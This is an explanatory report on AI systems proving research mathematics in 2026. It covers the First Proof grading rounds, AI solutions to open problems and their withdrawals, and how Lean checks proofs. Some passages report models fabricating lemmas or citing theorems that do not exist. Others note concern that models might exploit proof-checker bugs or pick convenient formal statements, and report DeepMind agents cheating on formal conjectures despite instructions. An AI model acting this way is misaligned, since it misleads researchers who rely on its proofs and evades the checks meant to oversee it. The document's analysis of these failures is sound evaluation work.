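The comments also show that experts often reject a long proof efficiently by asking whether the same argument would prove something they know to be false. The forty-case argument that n² + n is always even fails this test because it would also prove the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

Shmuel Weinberger used this method on a question about the symmetries of certain spaces. The models' proofs used only two general properties of these spaces. Weinberger knew of examples that have both properties but for which the conclusion is false, so no proof from those properties alone could work. The models also used a false lemma, which linked a number computed from a map to whether the map leaves any point fixed. Shifting the number line moves every point, so the lemma requires the number to be zero, but it is −1.

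Nikhil Srivastava posed an inequality about polynomials whose roots are all real. It fails for polynomials in general, so any proof has to use the fact that the roots are real, and the model's proof did not. Abouzaid likewise knew that the smoothing proofs had a gap before locating it, because they contained no discussion of whether the separate choices were compatible. Finding the faulty step in one of them took a careful reading.

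Experts can find errors in a written proof because they know which facts a correct proof must use and which similar statements are false. A reader who only checks that each sentence seems to follow from the last has neither advantage.

### June 2026: four verdicts

The second round was a formal test. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Another expert checked each human proof. The problems were also tried on several models with a 30-minute limit, and the organisers dropped two whose answers followed quickly from existing papers. The models solved none of the final ten.

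The organisers ran all four systems themselves. Each system got one attempt at the problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models repeatedly and check the output. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Aarhus led the ProofCouncil team, UCLA built the Moonshot Harness, and Princeton built Momus.

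Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, graded the solutions over two days at Harvard. The organisers hid the systems' identities behind random animal names. Two or three referees reported on each solution, and each chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The organisers then settled on a single verdict for each solution, counting "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" as passes. Nature called this the first test to use research-level problems that were absent from the training data and have mathematicians formally grade the solutions.

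The difference between minor and major revisions is a practical measure of how large a leap a proof may contain. A solution with an error or gap needed only minor revisions if the referees would trust a specialist to fix it and would not need to check the result. A correct and comprehensible proof also passed, no matter how badly it was written or referenced.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
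|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

In total, 17 of 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. Its main base model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved that problem on its own, so the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gave the best result as six or seven out of ten. Timeouts also corrupted parts of Momus's run, according to its developers.

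The UCLA harness, which used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model, passed the same five problems as that model did alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil solved two problems that the base model had failed, so a harness can help, but extra calls and checks do not always improve results.

### Claiming less and passing

A problem by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov shows how the referees treated a question that nobody could fully answer. Several people each have an independent chance p of winning a prize, and the prizes add up to 1, so the winners take p in total on average. For which values of p do the winners take at least p with probability at least p, however the prizes are divided?

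The statement fails for p = 0.4. With three equal prizes, the winners take at least 0.4 only if two or more people win, which has a probability of 35.2%, less than p. For p between one half and one, two equal prizes give a counterexample, because both people must win and p² is less than p. The hard cases are p up to one third. Milojević and Sudakov could prove the statement for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that covering the whole range might be about as hard as fully solving a conjecture that had been open for almost 40 years.

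ProofCouncil showed where the statement fails and proved it for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees thought the result for p = 2/k was new. They asked for only minor revisions, even though the solution had missed the connection to the old conjecture.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each produced a purported proof for the entire range up to one third. Each proof used two lemmas that are not in the papers it cited for them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. The corresponding ChatGPT lemma was so strong that even a slightly weaker version would settle a form of another open conjecture. The referees rejected both proofs. Momus also proved the 1/k cases, but its solution wrongly ruled out all other values above zero, and the referees rejected it too.

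The two systems that failed on this problem by overclaiming gave very similar arguments and used the same base model. If a harness uses one model both to write a proof and to check it, the check may miss the errors that model tends to make. ProofCouncil mainly used the same base model as those two systems, but it also called other models from Google and Anthropic. One problem isn't enough to tell whether the other models made the difference.

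### Where the missing step was

The June solutions often left out the hardest step, whereas human authors usually leave out the easy ones. Referees repeatedly found solutions that worked out routine parts in meticulous detail but supported the crucial claim only with "standard arguments" or an irrelevant citation. One passing solution even explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A rejected solution to another problem was mostly clear, but covered its most important step in one vague paragraph.

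The most extreme leap was in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for a geometry problem by Larry Guth. The model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and then easily deduced the answer. It attributed the theorem to one of Guth's papers, but all three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

A smaller error can be much harder to see. In a problem about a random process, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof needed a property to hold at every starting point. It cited a result that guarantees the property only at almost every starting point, which allows exceptions with probability zero. For example, a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half, but one half is still in that range. The model had correctly described the stronger property as the "key point" of its proof. The organisers thought a reader outside the field would struggle to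 isolate the error.

ProofCouncil solved this problem differently from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger result along the way. Its key estimate replaced the step that ChatGPT had missed. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

Some rejected solutions were openly incomplete rather than fluent errors. ProofCouncil made real progress on Guth's problem and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. Some solutions by UCLA and Momus also acknowledged gaps. OpenAI, by contrast, prompted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". This instruction leaves little room for abstention, but nobody ran the model without it, so its effect is unknown.

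The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether a system would solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months on the work behind their lattice problem, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Guth's problem took about two weeks of part-time work, and no system came close to solving it. A mathematician therefore can't safely accept a proof just because the problem seems easy.

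A solution could also pass without being fit to publish. On a problem based on Richard Schwartz's work on paper Möbius bands, ProofCouncil copied parts of Schwartz's argument almost line by line, including the labels, without citing the paper. A journal would probably have rejected the solution at once, but it passed under the rules because the mathematics was right.

Grading was difficult even with so many specialists. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". A system that quickly produces ten plausible proofs can create days of work for its readers, including time spent on proofs that turn out to be wrong.

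### October 2026: penalties for wrong answers

The third round introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than submit a wrong proof. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty experts again met to grade anonymous solutions, this time at Carnegie Mellon University. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long.

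According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its referees' scores averaged at least 0.5. A blank scored zero. The chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) marks only five problems as unsubmitted, all by Siege, so the other systems evidently answered all ten.

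| System | Submitted | Left blank | Correct | Submitted but below 0.5 | Correct among submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Siege | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| MerLean | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Solutions below 0.5 were not all equally bad, because a proof with some merit could fall just short.

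Siege, Anthropic's system built on Claude Opus 5.5, was the only one that abstained. It attempted five of the ten problems and got three right. That 60% accuracy was higher than MerLean's but lower than that of ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra, even though those two answered every problem. ProofCouncil solved all five problems that Siege attempted and four of the five that it left blank.

Abstaining may still have helped Siege. It raised Siege's accuracy from 30% to 60% if the five missing answers would all have been wrong, but lost five correct proofs if they would all have been right. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because First Proof had no answers to grade for those problems. The 60% figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only five submissions.

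The penalty changes how Siege compares with MerLean. Suppose every correct solution earned 1 point and every other submission lost 1, which would make answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. MerLean solved more problems, but it would score 4 − 6 = −2, while Siege would score 3 − 2 = 1. A mathematician who has to check everything might well prefer Siege's five proofs, two of which failed, to MerLean's ten, six of which failed.

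MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as base models, did worse than one of them did alone. ProofCouncil, which also used GPT-6 Astra, produced two more correct proofs than GPT-6 Astra did alone, but it cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36, or 52 times as much. GPT-6 Astra alone also solved the one problem out of ten that ProofCouncil missed.

First Proof found major errors in every solution from Humanize. Humanize uses Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The referees considered the system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight models lag much further behind in research mathematics than on general tests. That may be true, but the evidence comes from one harness with one model.

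Citations had improved since June but were still a weakness. Referees found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was often poor too, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

### Why the rounds cannot be pooled

It is tempting to add the rounds together and get a larger sample, but they measured different things:

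| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Anyone | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Informal comments | Four verdicts | Scores from −1 to 1 |
| Standard for success | None | At most minor revisions | Average of at least 0.5 |

The choice of problems also depended on the models available at the time. The ten February questions were chosen after about 20 had been tried on current models, and several models from that spring had already failed to solve the June problems. Because easier lemmas were less likely to be included, the 17 passes out of 39 in June are not an estimate of how often the tested systems could prove an ordinary research lemma.

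OpenAI's entry went from five correct solutions in June to seven in October, but the models, problems and pass marks were all different. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil also solved two more problems than before, for a total of nine. That comparison seems to credit it with seven in June, including a problem it never answered. If only graded solutions are counted, ProofCouncil went from six to nine.

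Comparisons within a round are fairer, but they rest on only ten problems. A system that can solve 70% of such problems would get at least nine right about 15% of the time, if its successes are independent. The gap between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra in October could therefore be partly luck. Humanize's ten failures are much harder to explain by luck.

Results that experts have not graded can't simply be added to the table either. Jiang and colleagues report that their own system, Ansatz, solved the same nine October problems as ProofCouncil, but a language model within Ansatz judged those proofs, and no expert has graded them. The same kind of check accepted Ansatz's full proofs for nine of the June problems, including the one by Guth that no system solved in the formal test. The proofs for both sets of problems may be correct.

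First Proof's organisers also knew that the problems had short proofs, because mathematicians had already solved them. Several problems stated the result and asked the system to prove it. An open conjecture, by contrast, may be false, and even if it is true, its shortest proof may be far longer than 12 pages or need ideas that nobody has had yet.

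## Published AI solutions to open problems: successes, withdrawals and audits

An open conjecture has no known answer to compare against, so someone has to check every proposed solution from scratch. The companies that build the models also decide which solutions to announce. Like case reports in medicine, their announcements therefore show that a system did something at least once, but rarely mention failed attempts.

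### Problems that were open only on a list

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. These problems are conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Bloom pointed out that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers rather than new proofs. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs.

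The mistake was in claiming that no earlier solution existed, not in the mathematics. The announcement depended on that claim, and a label on a website was weak evidence for it.

Finding the papers was still useful, because mathematicians had wasted effort on some problems that turned out to have known answers. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), list published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and published partial progress on ten others. At the end of October 2025, the site still listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

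The proof assistant Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several proofs of Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro produced in January 2026 and that another AI system, Aristotle, translated into Lean. Problem 397 turned out to have been solved already, as a question on China's 2012 selection test for its olympiad team. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and known methods were enough to solve it.

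Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind did something unusual in this area and reported how many problems they had tried. They took 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, used Gemini to screen possible solutions, and had human experts evaluate what was left. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises the outcome:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Seemingly new solution, found by the system alone | 5 | 0.7% |
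| Earlier solution located in the literature | 8 | 1.1% |
| Not resolved | 687 | 98.1% |

Liu counts four solved open problems rather than five. Such counts can shrink when someone finds that a problem had already been solved.

The 0.7% is the share of problems that got a new solution, not the share of the system's proofs that were correct. For the 687 unresolved problems, the system may have given a wrong proof, no answer, or a correct proof that the screening rejected. A proof can also be technically correct but useless if it answers a trivial reading of the question that Erdős did not intend.

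### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 has slightly fewer than 2n such pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements with somewhat more, and conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Disproving this requires showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

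Calculating examples doesn't help much. If ε is 0.01, a million points need only about 1.15 million pairs to reach n^1.01, and the ordinary grid already has almost 2 million. The grid's count drops below n^1.01 only at about 10³⁰ points, so a proof is needed to show that a construction keeps working as the number of points grows.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model produced the disproof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company found it while evaluating the model. Liu describes the construction as coming from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. The construction uses a Golod–Shafarevich argument, which number theorists use to show that certain towers of these systems never end.

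Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) refers to a shorter, human-verified version. Rewriting a proof is a stronger check than reading it, because the rewriters must supply any missing steps. According to Liu, many mathematicians thought the result worthy of a top journal because the method was so new. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, was impressed.

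Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This is some evidence that OpenAI's success was not a single lucky run, though it would have been better evidence if Anthropic had reported it before the conjecture was known to be false.

Other solutions were much easier to check because the model produced an object that anyone could test. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, announced Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2000 for which none was known. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the places. The smallest of the twelve has 668 rows, and a computer can check it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

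In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a certain determinant made from a polynomial map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two different points to the same place. The counterexample is a map in three variables that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant and evaluating the map at the two points. The conjecture remained open in two variables, the case that experts care about most.

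Checkers test a table or map of this kind the same way even if the model guessed it, so the size of the leap that led to it doesn't matter. The unit distance disproof needed an argument as well as a construction, so its checkers had to examine the steps of the argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is defined by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for real numbers s greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, its zeros, the points where it equals zero, have real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that these zeros all have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value.

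Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge didn't publish an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof took months of repeated work with an expert guiding the model, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

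*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) reported that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors on the day it was released, too soon for anyone to have read the whole proof. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof and the formal statement it proves. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people had also compiled the code themselves.

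The proof contains every step a checker needs, but it explains very little to people about why the hypothesis is true. Terence Tao placed it at the far end of a range from proofs that people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. Konstantin Kakaes predicted in *Quanta Magazine* that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, if the code passed its checks.

That day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months studying the draft. Roughly eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers using AI models had found problems and reported them. A long proof by a person can evidently also look convincing for months, and language models may be good at finding the problems in it.

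### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts named no human authors. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned in accompanying notes of possible errors in results that had no formal proof.

The quality of the evidence varied by problem. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Only 21% were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs, which usually take much more work to check than a table or a map.

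In one of the machine-checked results, a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no zero in the critical strip has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result ruled out a quarter of the strip. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which makes a trick unlikely. Alpöge's proof went much further the following month. With a bound of 7/8, the estimated number of primes below 10¹⁶ could be off by roughly 10¹⁴, while the Riemann hypothesis allows an error of roughly 10⁸.

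Another paper took up a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page paper relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed as of 10 October. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the final result would have only an 86% chance of having a valid proof.

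Reading 722 papers takes far longer than posting them. Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning, from a few weeks earlier, that people who publish AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift a lot of work onto other researchers.

### One sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and therefore a construction that two other manuscripts used.

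As an invented example of how an error can spread in this way, suppose a paper tries to prove that n² + 1 is never prime when n is greater than 2. It factors n² + 1 as (n − 1)(n + 1), which actually equals n² − 1. The wrong sign invalidates the proof, and the conclusion is also false, because n = 4 gives 17, which is prime.

Suppose that two later papers rely on the first paper to divide n² + 1 objects into n − 1 equal groups, and that every step after that is correct. When n = 4, the arrangement they describe doesn't exist, because 17 objects don't divide into three equal groups. Someone who checked only the new reasoning in the later papers would find no error.

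The theorem in this example is false, but other withdrawn theorems may be true and lack a proof. A sign error may also be easy to repair. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts within days of the release, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in research mathematics.

The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, count only errors that somebody found in the first day, when most of the papers could have had few careful readers. The share of manuscripts that were wrong could be higher. If 72 of them (10%) had a fatal error, and each error had a 4% chance of being found within a day, OpenAI would have withdrawn about three manuscripts, the same number as if only three had been wrong and readers had caught them all.

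The 722 manuscripts also can't be treated as separate tests. One wrong sign invalidated three of them, and an error in a result that many others use could invalidate more. The number of failures is one if we count original fatal errors, and 17 if we count the papers that OpenAI withdrew or revised.

Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so this kind of mistake is mainly a danger for the results without a complete Lean proof. It can also remain in the paper when a result has such a proof, since the paper and the Lean code may use different arguments.

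### An audit of eleven preprints

Nie and colleagues searched much more thoroughly for errors in just eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. Liu, who worked on the audit, says the preprints came from the October release. The team used OSVerify, a system in which one model flags possible errors and another checks whether each is real and serious.

OSVerify found substantive mathematical mistakes in all eleven preprints, and human experts confirmed them. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. The main conclusion of every paper still held after revision.

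Every paper in this audit contained at least one mistake, but none had a wrong main conclusion. The main conclusion matters most to a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true. Mistakes elsewhere in the proof also matter to someone who plans to reuse an intermediate lemma.

Eleven papers are too few to rule out a sizeable rate of fatal errors. If one preprint in ten had a wrong main conclusion, a random sample of eleven would still include none of them about 31% of the time. The eleven also addressed central problems, so they may have received more attention before release than the rest. OSVerify can miss errors, so a preprint that survived its revisions may still contain others.

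OSVerify's developers also used it to check a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. It found a mistake in an earlier version of the paper that human readers and twelve rounds of review with leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI had missed.

### Success rates without the failures

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. All ten came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not mention how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If the model solved one problem in ten, the cost per solution would be closer to $20,000.

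The missing number of attempts matters to someone deciding whether to try the model on a new problem, because ten successes could come from ten attempts or from a thousand. It doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true.

Liu reports that researchers in the relevant fields said key ideas in the August results may have come from their own unpublished work. If so, the proofs would be just as correct, but they would be weaker evidence that the model can make such leaps by itself.

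OpenAI disclosed more about the October release, including the approximate number of problems attempted. The success rate still depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's count | About 234 | 5.9% |
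| A complete Lean proof of the result | About 156 | 3.9% |

Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The model had not necessarily become worse, because OpenAI may have chosen harder problems in October, and it used much less computing power on each problem than in some earlier work, which involved thousands of agents at once.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company attempted almost eleven problems for every one that led to a published result, so if the failed attempts used the same amount, each published result took the equivalent of about 32 hours.

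The published results also don't show whether the other 3,600 or so attempts mostly ended in wrong proofs or with the model reporting that it had failed. If most ended in wrong proofs, even a good check would probably have missed some, but there would have been far fewer to miss if the model had reported failure instead.

OpenAI published the prompts and condensed accounts of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Leech and colleagues object to the company calling these accounts reasoning traces. For the other results, outsiders can check the proof but can learn little about how the model reached it or how often it went wrong on the way.

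Academic developers select their examples too. Liu's notes compare AI systems that Liu helped build against other leading models. In one case, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof of a result in algebra, while Rethlas, which runs GPT-5.5 in a loop with a checker, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu's systems do better in all six comparisons listed. Liu describes the results as selected and the notes as biased towards personal experience, so the six wins don't measure how often the systems help.

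A success rate is easier to interpret when someone other than the developer chooses the problems and the failures are public. On the ten First Proof problems from February 2026, expert reviewers judged about five solutions from an unreleased OpenAI model to be correct. A majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research system. The sample was small and there was no limit on human help, but neither company could leave its unsolved problems out of the count.

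## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave open

Thirty mathematicians needed two days to grade 39 solutions in First Proof's June round, and even careful readers can miss a wrong step. A proof checker such as Lean instead tests every step mechanically. This rules out leaps inside the proof, but someone still has to establish that the theorem stated in Lean says the same thing as the problem people meant.

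### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete Lean proof that n² + n is always even:

```
import Mathlib

theorem even_sum (n : ℕ) : Even (n^2 + n) := by
  have h : n^2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. The next line states the theorem for any natural number n. Mathlib defines a number as `Even` if it equals r + r for some r. The last three lines prove the theorem by factoring n² + n as n(n + 1), substituting the factored form into the statement, and citing a Mathlib theorem that n(n + 1) is always even.

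The word `ring` runs a tactic, a program that looks for a derivation, here of an algebraic identity. Lean assembles the whole proof into one fully detailed derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the stated theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that it makes no difference whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof. If a faulty tactic produces a bad derivation, the kernel rejects it.

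If the author deletes the two lines about factoring, Lean reports an error, because the last line supplies a fact about n(n + 1) where one about n² + n is required. Most readers would do the factoring in their heads and not notice a gap. One line of Lean can still cover a lot of reasoning, but only if a tactic finds every step in between.

The forty-case argument also fails. Lean will accept a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n below 40, but no rule of logic leads from that to the separate claim that it is prime for every n.

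Authors can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will give a warning but still let other theorems build on the unfinished one. Authors can also declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any `sorry`. Mathlib uses three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and one concerns treating related objects as equal. Anything else on the list needs an explanation.

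The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone had asked it to. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. A public comparison now covers 36 checkers.

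### When the theorem is the wrong one

Lean checks that a proof follows from the definitions, but it can't tell whether a definition means what its name suggests. Here is an example with a small mistake:

```
def InfinitelyOften (P : ℕ → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ n : ℕ, P n

theorem many_primes :
    InfinitelyOften (fun n => Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)) :=
  fun N => ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

The theorem appears to state that n² + n + 41 is prime for infinitely many n, but its definition of "infinitely many" is wrong. A correct definition would require that for every N, some n *greater than N* has the property. This definition omits "greater than N", so a single example is enough, and the proof uses n = 0, which gives 41. The proof has no gaps and needs no unusual axioms, but it doesn't show that there are infinitely many such n. If the author adds the missing condition, Lean rejects the proof,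 because 0 is not greater than N.

A wrong definition can also make a theorem false. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ disproves it. This kind of mistake is less dangerous than one that makes the theorem easier, which can go unnoticed, because nobody will manage to prove the false statement.

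In January 2026, Lean users discussed someone's claim to have formalized a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). The formalization's definition of a smooth solution contained an equation that could never hold, because one side was an ordinary real number and the other was not. No solution could meet this definition, so proving that none existed should have been trivial.

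It is easiest to check that a formal statement matches the claimed theorem when the statement is short and its definitions are widely used. OpenAI's October theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 is a good example, because its nine-line statement uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues also point to an outside replication of the check.

Other statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard's two examples are the Hodge conjecture, for which people have so far written only a statement, and the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups.

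| Statement | Lean code it needs beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| No zeta zeros above 7/8 | 9 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines |

The company Axiom Math used AI to formalize the proof of the classification. Many of its 5,600 lines define the sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably omit a real one, making the theorem false. But a successful proof would not expose a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple group" that covers too few groups.

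A paper and its Lean code may also prove different things. Although 42% of OpenAI's October results had complete Lean proofs, Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4.

For example, a package on Reservoir, Lean's package index, contains a proof about the unit distance problem. It shows that for any constant C, some large sets of n points have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs exactly one unit apart, which contradicts a bound that Erdős conjectured in 1946. OpenAI's theorem is stronger because its extra exponent stays above a fixed positive number, while C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The package's description explains this difference, but its axiom list contains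 only the standard three axioms and would be the same for either theorem.

If a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, it could choose a statement that is convenient to prove. A 2026 test of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems found no systematic gaming of this kind, and between 87% and 99% of the models' Lean code compiled. But Google DeepMind found that some agents working on formal conjectures cheated even after being told not to, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. It is safest for someone else to set the formal statement before the model starts.

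### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

Mathlib already had such a statement for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then s has real part 1/2. The negative even numbers are the well-understood exceptions. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

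Eight days before Levent Alpöge released the proof, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Torres summarises them as statement match, whether Lean can compile the code, whether the theorem it proves is really the one stated, and whether a kernel bug let the proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these as their criteria.

The third question matters because a project of 17 million lines could contain its own altered definition. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, so that the comparison with Alpöge's theorem would not depend on the project's own definitions.

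For the fourth question, they exported the proof as plain data, which can't run code. Compiling a Lean project can run code that its author wrote, and malicious code might interfere with the check. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the export. Two of them, including Breitner's con-leche, come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

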